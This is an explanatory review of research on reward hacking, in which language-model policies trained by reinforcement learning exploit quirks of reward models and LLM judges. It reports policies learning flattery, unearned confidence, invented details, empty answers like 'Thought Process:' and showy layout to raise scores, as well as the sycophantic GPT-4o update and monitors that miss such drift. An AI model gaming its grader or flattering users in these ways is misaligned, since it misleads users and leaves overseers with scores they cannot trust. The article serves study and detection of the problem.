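# Can a language model learn to exploit the quirks of its own grader?

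## Policies, graders and the ways a policy can fit one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores. The model answers prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it on models that have already learnt to predict text, to make them more helpful in conversation and better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Most of what people want from an answer can't be tested exactly, so the score comes from a substitute, very often another language model, and these substitutes make mistakes. A model that trains against one for long enough may learn its mistakes and biases along with the intended skill, or instead of it.

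Researchers call the model in training the policy because it chooses an output for each prompt. The grader is whatever scores that output. They call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score without achieving what the score should measure.

### The training loop

Many recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt from the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The grader scores each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the spread of the scores, and updates the policy to make answers above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. This repeats with new batches of prompts for hundreds of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that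 an answer's score matters only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

So a grader can be quite wrong and do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the grader ranks answers exactly as a perfect one would, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. An error can do harm only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If one of the eight answers earns a bonus for something the developers do not care about and lands above the mean because of it, the policy becomes slightly more likely to do the same again. A quirk is a grader's tendency to reward something other than the intended quality, with length and flattery as familiar examples.

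### Kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model with an added output that returns a number. It learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked the better one. It then scores new answers.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, sometimes after fine-tuning for the task. It can pick the better of two answers or mark one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues mostly used the second format, with marks from 0 to 9, because comparing pairs takes far more computation inside GRPO. They rewarded the policy with the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, to get a finer signal.

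When the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, grading a mathematics problem only requires checking that two answers match. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used judges without one. The prompt contained a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured Yes over No. Wang's claim that such a judge scores plausibility, not correctness, is perhaps a little strong. A capable judge can work out the problem itself, and in Wang's runs the larger judge of each family ended up accepting fewer of the policy's wrong answers than the smaller one.

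A rubric grader is an LLM judge that checks the answer against a written list of criteria, usually weighted. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how rubrics extended reinforcement learning from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, to creative writing and health advice. Because an LLM applies the rubric, its biases also affect the reward. People can be graders too, and they also have quirks, but they are too slow and expensive to score every answer in a long training run.

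### Where the worry comes from

Most later work builds on a measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on those labels, and policies were trained against the proxies. As the policies trained, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Larger proxies had a smaller β.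 The policy's size made little difference, with the gold score peaking at almost the same distance for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues did not expect these results to cover policies that actively manipulate their grader, which the models of the time were too weak to do, and they advised caution about extrapolating to models that could.

Two 2026 studies find the same pattern with LLM judges. Liu and colleagues find it when the judge gives its mark without reasoning first, and Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, find it when judges compare short stories. Wang found a different pattern, with no early stretch in which the judge helped, after training a small policy on school arithmetic against a judge with no reference answer. The judge's acceptance of the policy's answers to unseen problems rose from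 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. More preference data postpones the problem, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the quality a policy can gain grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Habit, rule or belief

When a policy's score rises while the quality of its output falls, something has gone wrong with the fit between policy and grader. This pattern does not show what the policy has learnt, and "exploiting the grader's quirks" could describe at least three different possibilities.

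The weakest claim is that the policy picks up habits its grader happened to reward. For example, if a few answers that open with a compliment score above their group's mean, compliments become more common. This can happen without the policy having any concept of a grader. Wahi points out that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system on the scorer's weak spots. Best-of-*n* sampling shows this without any training. It draws *n* answers from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. As *n* grows, the scorer's mistakes have more chances to determine which answer is returned.

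A stronger claim is that the policy learns a rule that applies the grader's preferences to prompts the grader never scored. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports an example from an experiment with questions about the capitals of former states. Four rejected answers among 750 training questions were enough to make a Llama model (Meta's open-weight family) give up most of a category of 187 answers that it knew. The line between a habit and a rule is not sharp, since a policy that compliments everyone will also do so on new prompts. But a habit of style needs only repetition, whereas here a few verdicts on particular answers changed how the policy treated a whole kind of question. Finding such a rule requires looking at prompts outside the training set.

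The strongest claim is that the policy represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "reward-seeking" for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A policy can earn high reward without being reward-seeking in this sense. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and setting, so a model might reason about graders in a coding task but never in ordinary chat.

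Reward-seeking is hard to catch because, as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, a policy that seeks high grades gives the same answers as one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite statements about what the grader rewards (synthetic document fine-tuning), then compare what the copies do. The documents should not affect behaviour that is only a habit, but a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader should follow the new belief without any new rewards, and that belief may be mistaken.

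### Splitting a gain into parts

How much of a policy's improvement is real is a separate matter from how the policy came by it, and a bit of arithmetic helps. Wang and colleagues write a rubric judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. For the question of whether a policy has fitted one particular grader, the bias needs splitting once more:

score = quality + shared flaw + grader-specific quirk + noise

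A quirk is grader-specific if other competent graders do not have it. A flaw is shared if many of them have it, so swapping one grader for another does not reveal it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in its method for combining judges. It models their scores as depending on a hidden true quality and on hidden confounders, such as a preference for wordiness, that affect several judges at once.

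The shared term reflects real flaws that graders have in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of answers with known winners. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies did not help much, because frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. A frontier judge and a small open-weight one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. These errors were measured on a fixed set of answers. Training could amplify some of them and never touch others, so the figures establish that shared flaws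 exist, but not how large they become in a policy.

In this invented example, a policy trains against one grader, the training grader. Afterwards, a held-out grader scores the policy's answers to the same set of questions, and the answers are also scored against a hidden key of correct answers. Neither the held-out grader nor the answer key played any part in the reward. All scores are from 0 to 10.

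| Scored by | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Held-out grader | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Hidden answer key | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The policy's score rises by 3.0 points on the training grader but only 1.2 on the held-out grader, so 1.8 points are specific to the training grader. Measured against the answer key, only 0.2 of the 1.2 points is real improvement. The other 1.0 comes from flaws that both graders share. Someone who had only the two graders would have overestimated the policy's real improvement by a factor of six. The subtraction also can't show whether the 1.8 points came from a habit, a rule or a belief, because it works the same way for each.

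The subtraction rests on several assumptions, most of which real experiments don't fully meet. One is that both graders score on the same scale. Raychev and colleagues rated their policies twice, once with the judge that had trained them and once with a reference judge. Under the reference judge, one policy's rating peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. Those two ratings can be compared because they come from the same judge. But each judge's ratings come from a separate contest with its own scale, so subtracting one judge's rating from the other's would give a meaningless number. Gao and colleagues solved part of this problem by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. The units must also match. If a point from the held-out grader in the example were worth two from the training grader, its gain of 1.2 would be 2.4 in the training grader's units, and the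 specific part would shrink from 1.8 to 0.6.

The comparison also has to use changes in score rather than final scores. The two graders are 2.3 points apart after training, but they were already half a point apart before it because one is more lenient. Wahi also recommends subtracting the starting gap from the final gap, and reporting both scores separately.

The calculation also assumes that the held-out grader is as sensitive as the training grader to quality and to the shared flaw, and that it has no quirk of its own that training affected. Suppose the policy learnt to write long answers, which the training grader rewards, and the held-out grader deducts half a point for length. Without that penalty, the held-out grader would have shown a gain of 1.7, and the specific part would be 1.3. "Specific" therefore always means specific relative to the chosen held-out grader, and choosing a different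 one can move points between the quirk and the shared flaw. There must also be enough answers for noise to average out, and the parts must add up without interacting. If a judge rewards confidence only in answers that are already fluent, for example, there is no clear way to divide the points between the two.

The answer key matters most because it alone separates shared flaw from quality. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) covers the case where the builders of a reference set share the judges' biases. The split is then wrong, and the error doesn't show in the numbers. In the example, the 0.2 would rise and the 1.0 would fall, but the total would still be 3.0. The paper offers a way to estimate this contamination, but every real panel of judges in its tests failed the check that the estimate depends on.

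Short stories have no answer key, so researchers use a reference judge instead. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of stories. Those stories were all by human writers, so, as they acknowledge, the result does not establish that the judge is reliable on what a policy writes late in training. Their training judges also learnt from the reference judge's labels, so if they picked up any of its quirks, the reference judge would score a policy that exploited those quirks as writing better stories.

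## Quirks measured in graders and quirks planted in them

Researchers can look for a grader's quirks before any policy trains against it. They take an answer, change something that should not matter, and check whether the score changes. This shows how much a policy would gain from a quirk, but not whether the policy would find it. To test that, researchers plant a known quirk in a grader and train a policy against that grader.

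### What five reward models wrongly favour

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in five reward models. Three are Skywork models, one of which led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model picks the better answer. The fourth is from AllenAI. The fifth, built on the older language model DeBERTa, is much weaker than the rest.

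To measure length bias, the researchers generated three answers to each of a set of school arithmetic problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. A grader that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding, but none of the five graders did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but picked the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

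The test for overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of one of two answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models scored the unhedged one higher. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. A policy trained against any of them could earn reward by sounding sure, even without good reason.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate at which the reward models agreed with it ranged from 24 per cent (the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family) to 63 per cent (DeBERTa). AllenAI's model agreed with 99.6 per cent of correct suggestions, but also with 58 per cent of wrong ones.

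The other two biases, position and style, are less familiar. Moving the correct option in multiple-choice questions between positions A and D shifted the results by 2 to 28 per cent, depending on the model. To test for style bias, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Even a correlation of 0.4 would account for only about 16 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

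Whether swapping graders exposes a bias depends on the bias's direction in each grader. The length bias ran in opposite directions in DeBERTa and several newer models, so a policy that learnt to pad its answers, and kept doing so on new questions, would lose points when the grader changed. All five models penalised hedging and were swayed by wrong suggestions. A policy that learnt to sound certain would therefore keep its unearned points under all of them. The five graders are not fully independent, though, because the three Skywork models share a training recipe.

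Some of these biases have a simple repair. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction inside the model. Whenever the model scored something new, they removed the part of its activation that lay along that direction. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. With best-of-64 sampling on open-ended prompts, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt dropped from 0.10 to 0.04. The repair could not make a reward model agree less with mistaken users without side effects, such as making it agree less with users who were right. Fein and colleagues trained no policy, so they did not test how many of these biases a policy would learn.

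### Letting a language model look for quirks

All of those tests began with a guess about what a grader might favor. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model come up with the guesses. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, the leaderboard-topping reward model that Fein and colleagues also tested.

Their definition of a bias uses two graders, a reward model and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an attribute *A*, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", a language model rewrites answers to add *A* while changing as little else as possible. *R*(*A*) is the average change in reward when *A* is present. *J*(*A*) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with *A*, counting ties as half. *A* counts as a bias if *R*(*A*) is above zero and *J*(*A*) is below one half, meaning that *A* raises the reward on average but the judge more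 often prefers the version without it.

The search begins with prompts on a narrow topic. Several open models answer them, the reward model scores the answers, and an LLM reads the answers and scores and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. The pipeline tests each proposal on rewritten pairs and keeps the most promising. Another LLM suggests variations on those, and the cycle repeats. At the end, three models from different companies do the rewriting, so that the way one model rewrites is less likely to produce a false result.

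One chain of proposals shows why the repetition helps. On prompts asking for opinions about politicians, an early proposal was "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward. Repeated words lowered it further. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces between words, raised it by 0.41 on the batch used at that step, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced text in only 3 per cent of pairs. The reward model also gave triple-spaced text higher rewards on many other conversational topics, though not all.

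The other striking find, which is easier to imagine in a real product, concerned questions about events that never happened. The search proposed adding a short quotation from a named official, with no source. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then tested a broader attribute of their own, specific invented details that were subtly false. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the embellished answers in only 16 per cent of pairs. Altogether the search produced 17 candidates on 7 of its 20 topics, and 10 passed a strict significance test for both graders on unseen prompts.

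The two-grader definition of bias misses any flaw that Skywork-V2-8B shares with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of prompts also affects which biases appear. In a preliminary check of formatting, the reward model favoured bulleted or numbered lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also warn that a policy might never learn some of these biases. None of the sampled answers they checked had triple spaces. If a policy never produces triple spaces, its exposure (how often it produces a pattern, times how often the grader wrongly accepts it) is zero, however much the reward model would have favoured them. Some other candidate biases were far more common. For example, about a third of the sampled replies to people who believed in a conspiracy theory already told them that their vigilance was responsible scepticism.

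### Whether judges favour their own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote. Family preference is its tendency to favour text by related models, such as two sizes of Qwen. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't establish either, because a strong model may well have written the best answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question with the names hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. For each answer, they therefore compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven judges. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average. All eight favoured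 their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, which suggests that judges respond to something in the text itself and don't need to know who wrote it. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so there is no outside check yet on whether a judge that disagreed with the other seven was wrong.

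In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges partly on coding and instruction-following tasks in which a program can tell whether an answer meets each criterion. They measured how often each judge passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tasks most judges were above 1, with 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97 per cent of criteria, so its ratio compares two small error rates and makes the bias sound worse than it is. On instruction following, most ratios lay between 1 and 1.5, and only two judges were clearly above 1. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

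A judge that recognises quality may still favour its own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers that two benchmark judges had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Several leading models among the 20 tested could reliably tell good answers from bad ones and still clearly favoured their own. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges also differed in how they treated their own model families. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge gave Gemma models a win rate 3.8 points higher and a Llama judge gave Llama models one 2.6 points higher, while a Qwen judge gave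 Qwen models one 2.8 points lower. Self-preference is common in recent judges and large in a few, but anyone choosing a judge would have to measure it for that model.

Familiarity is the most likely reason that judges favour text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models, and no judge scored its own answers. Judges' support for candidates from their own family was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher than other judges' support for the same candidates. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word piece by word piece, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

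Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a policy learns self-preference from its judge. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models improve only by their own standards, but they trained no policy. The size of a judge's self-preference is a poor guide to what a policy would learn. If a judge gave the same bonus to everything that a related policy wrote, GRPO would subtract the bonus along with the group's mean. A preference among the policy's own answers, such as one for predictable text, could remain after the subtraction. Training might then pull a policy towards text that is most predictable to its judge, even if the two come from different families. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one policy under judges from different families and checking whether each copy's writing became more predictable to its own judge than to the others.

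*QUBRIC* (2026) carried out the first half of that design by training the same policy under three different judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the results as comparable in quality, but scores from one outside judge can't show whether each policy had drifted towards its own judge's style. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) deliberately corrupted the preference labels of a policy that acts as its own judge. Over three rounds, one of the study's scores fell by 12.9 points when the judge changed along with the policy, and rose by 0.3 when the judge stayed frozen. The loop amplified the error, but that can happen even when a judge doesn't favour its own text. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also trained a policy on its own model's verdicts, and the blind spot it learnt was one that judges share.

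### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Quirks in human graders have affected a product that millions of people use. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness and safety, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

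The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

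This is good evidence that a change in reward can alter a model's manner within one update, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison run without the feedback signal.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so the trial users probably had the same weakness for agreeable answers as the people whose feedback had trained the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later described that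 decision as "the wrong call".

### CHERRL, a grader with a known quirk

In a case like GPT-4o's, several changes arrive together and nobody knows exactly what the grader was rewarding. Wang and colleagues removed both difficulties by building the quirk themselves. Their system is called CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, and it uses two judges, both of them Qwen3.5-27B. The first marks each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The second checks whether the answer has one chosen feature. The policy trains on the combined score:

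combined score = clean score + α × *b*

*b* is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, which the main experiments set at 0.5. That is half the range of the clean score, so a mediocre answer with the feature can match an excellent one without it. The bonus only has an effect when some answers to a prompt have the feature and others don't.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains conversations about health. For each set, they planted rewards for four features, one per run. The lexical feature was the use of certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone feature was the use of blessings and warm farewells. The self-praise feature was telling the reader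 how well the answer had met the request, and the format feature was a rigid three-part structure.

To determine when a policy started exploiting a bonus, Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities at each training step. The first is the average gap between the combined score and the clean score. Since the gap comes entirely from the bonus, it equals 0.5 times the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature. The second is the share of answers with a combined score of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, according to a simple text-matching rule. They smoothed both over five steps, then found the first step at which the gap reached 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the text-matched share reached 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent, for each of the 12 combinations of thresholds. They took the most frequent of the 12 resulting steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

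Onset marks the point at which the policy has substantially adopted the feature, whether or not the clean score falls. Any harm has to be measured separately. In the exploited runs, the clean score levelled off or declined after onset while the combined score kept rising.

| Tasks | Planted feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
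| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | not exploited | – |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not exploited | – |

The policy exploited six of the eight planted features. Everything except the bonus stayed fixed, and a run without any bonus provided a comparison. This is among the most direct causal evidence in the field that a policy will learn a feature that is rewarded only because of its grader's error.

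### Why some features came early

Wang and colleagues propose that the odds ratio in the table's last column explains the spread of onsets. They took the answers from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation had begun, and separated the good ones, with a clean score above 0.5, from the rest. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that one of the other answers has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise on VerInstruct means self-praise was noticeably rarer in good answers.

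Ordinary training favours good answers, so it also makes whatever features they happen to have more common. A feature with a ratio near or above 1 is therefore already fairly common by the time the bonus starts to have an effect. Ordinary training works against self-praise, because answers that contain it tend to lose points on the rubric. Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio always goes with a later onset.

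Each set still has only three runs, and the supplementary experiments fit less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With the smaller bonus, the lexical feature on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format feature on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), so it should have appeared later, but it appeared at step 133 and the format feature at step 316. The larger bonus produced the same reversal, with onsets at steps 70 and 262. The misfit may arise because these comparisons are between different sets of tasks, but they make the odds ratio look like one influence among several.

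How often the policy produces a feature in the first place may also affect whether it learns to exploit that feature. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation for the two features that the policy never exploited. Warm farewells are rare in answers to technical instructions, and rigid three-part structures are rare in health advice, so the second judge may have had too few chances to give the bonus. They expect that the policy would have found both with much longer training, but they did not test this.

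Once the policy had found a feature, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It managed the required words every time, the tone in 99 per cent of attempts and self-praise in 95 per cent, but the format in only 66 per cent. The format's rise took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, which suggests that it was slowed by the policy's lack of skill rather than by too small a reward.

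### What the bonus cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished policies on benchmarks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. The policies that had exploited a bonus on VerInstruct scored lower than the untrained model, at 27.3 for the lexical and format features and 23.7 for self-praise. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies with the lexical and tone bonuses kept some of that improvement, scoring 44.4 and 43.2, but the self-praising policy fell to 36.1.

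A third benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge to compare pairs of answers, would not have revealed much of this. The policy that had learnt self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, above both the untrained model (10.3) and the cleanly trained one (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours some of the same features that the planted bonus rewarded. If so, a held-out grader rewarded the same habit that had lowered the policy's IFBench score by eight points.

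A planted bonus is also much simpler than a natural quirk. It is either present or absent, has the same size for every answer, and adds to the score without interacting with anything else. Natural quirks occur several at a time and depend on context. For example, the reward model that favoured lists did so only in how-to guides. Some natural quirks are hard to separate from good judgement, as Fein and colleagues found with sycophancy, and many are probably weaker than a planted bonus. The experiment's result of six out of eight therefore can't be used to estimate what fraction of a real grader's quirks a policy would learn.

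The clean judge is an ordinary LLM judge with no added bonus, and it presumably has quirks of its own that the policy could learn unnoticed. Two of the researchers marked answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That agreement is close enough to track a bonus of 0.5, but the comparison could easily miss a natural quirk worth a twentieth of the scale.

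### Finding the onset from training logs

Developers of real systems have no clean score to compare with, but they do have logs of what the policy wrote at each step and what score it received. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, that works from these logs alone. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but no information about the bonus or the feature.

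The agent first compares answers from early and late in training and guesses what has changed. It then writes code to count the suspected pattern at a few steps, narrows down where the count rises, and reads answers from that range closely before naming a step. In one run, it noticed the "feel free" closings on HealthBench, traced their rise, and named step 91, which exactly matched the reference onset.

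Over the six exploited runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total. Most of that came from the format feature, which spread so gradually that the agent's answer of 383 still fell within the reference range. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, missed by 198 to 420 steps in total, depending on the model behind it. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and one can see the problem only by comparing many answers over time.

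The agent identified when the change began more accurately than it described what had changed. On HealthBench, it called the lexical feature "length inflation", even though it cited the "feel free" closings as evidence. One version of the agent placed the start of self-praise within a step of the reference but called it a formatting template. A developer who relied on those labels might fix the wrong part of the grader.

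The bigger gap in the evidence is the rate of false alarms. Every run in the test had a single planted feature and contained exploitation. The agent can end a search without raising an alarm, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often it does so on runs without exploitation, where a policy's style also changes as it improves. They could have tested this on the two runs whose bonus the policy never exploited and on the runs with no bonus.

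## Which flaw in a judge a policy finds first

The bonus in CHERRL was a single flaw of known size. An ordinary LLM judge has many flaws, and a policy that trains against it tends to exploit only one or two of them. Some training runs that went wrong by accident give a rough idea of which ones, and later experiments tested whether the exploited flaws could be predicted before training.

### Runs that went wrong

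*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from a public dataset. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word pieces). The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. Its whole answer was "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time, and most of the other answers were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of these empty answers correct.

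Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty answers, even with the correct answer in the prompt, because they solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, its average acceptance of ten empty answers fell from 88 per cent to zero on school arithmetic and from 79 to 3 per cent on competition mathematics. It fell from 51 to 5 per cent on one set of general questions but only from 62 to 50 per cent on another, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

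The judge's weakness also doesn't explain why the policy settled on "Thought process:" as its opener. On competition mathematics, the judge accepted that opener 88 per cent of the time, "Solution" 89 per cent and a lone colon 87 per cent. All three would have earned about the same reward, yet the finished policy almost never used the other two.

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across a subtler failure while comparing mixtures of rewards in 16 runs, with four models each trained on four mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o checked its answers against the reference. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, over a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions that the policy had never trained on, jumped from about 5 to 95 per cent.

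Su then looked at the policy's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of them correct, far below the peak of the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Only 6.7 per cent of the answers contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than the 8.0 per cent before training. Among the answers that GPT-4o marked correct, 85 per cent did not contain the reference answer.

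The policy had learnt to write longer answers full of headers, bold text and bullet points, often with an invented section called "Key context". To check that this layout was raising the marks, Su asked GPT-4o to restyle the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the share marked correct rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. Su reports no check that the content stayed the same, and GPT-4o may have corrected a few answers. But the trained policy's own answers are good evidence by themselves, because their marks rose while their accuracy did not.

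Twelve of the 16 runs in the sweep drew some or all of their reward from GPT-4o's marks on HotpotQA, and eleven of those twelve looked normal. All twelve policies could have exploited GPT-4o's bias toward tidy layout, so the bias alone can't have caused the failure. The choice of model, the mixture of rewards or luck in sampling must have contributed, but Su ran each combination only once, so it's impossible to say which. Su later replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. But only one run in twelve failed under the old prompt, so it would take a fair number of normal runs to show that the new prompt helped.

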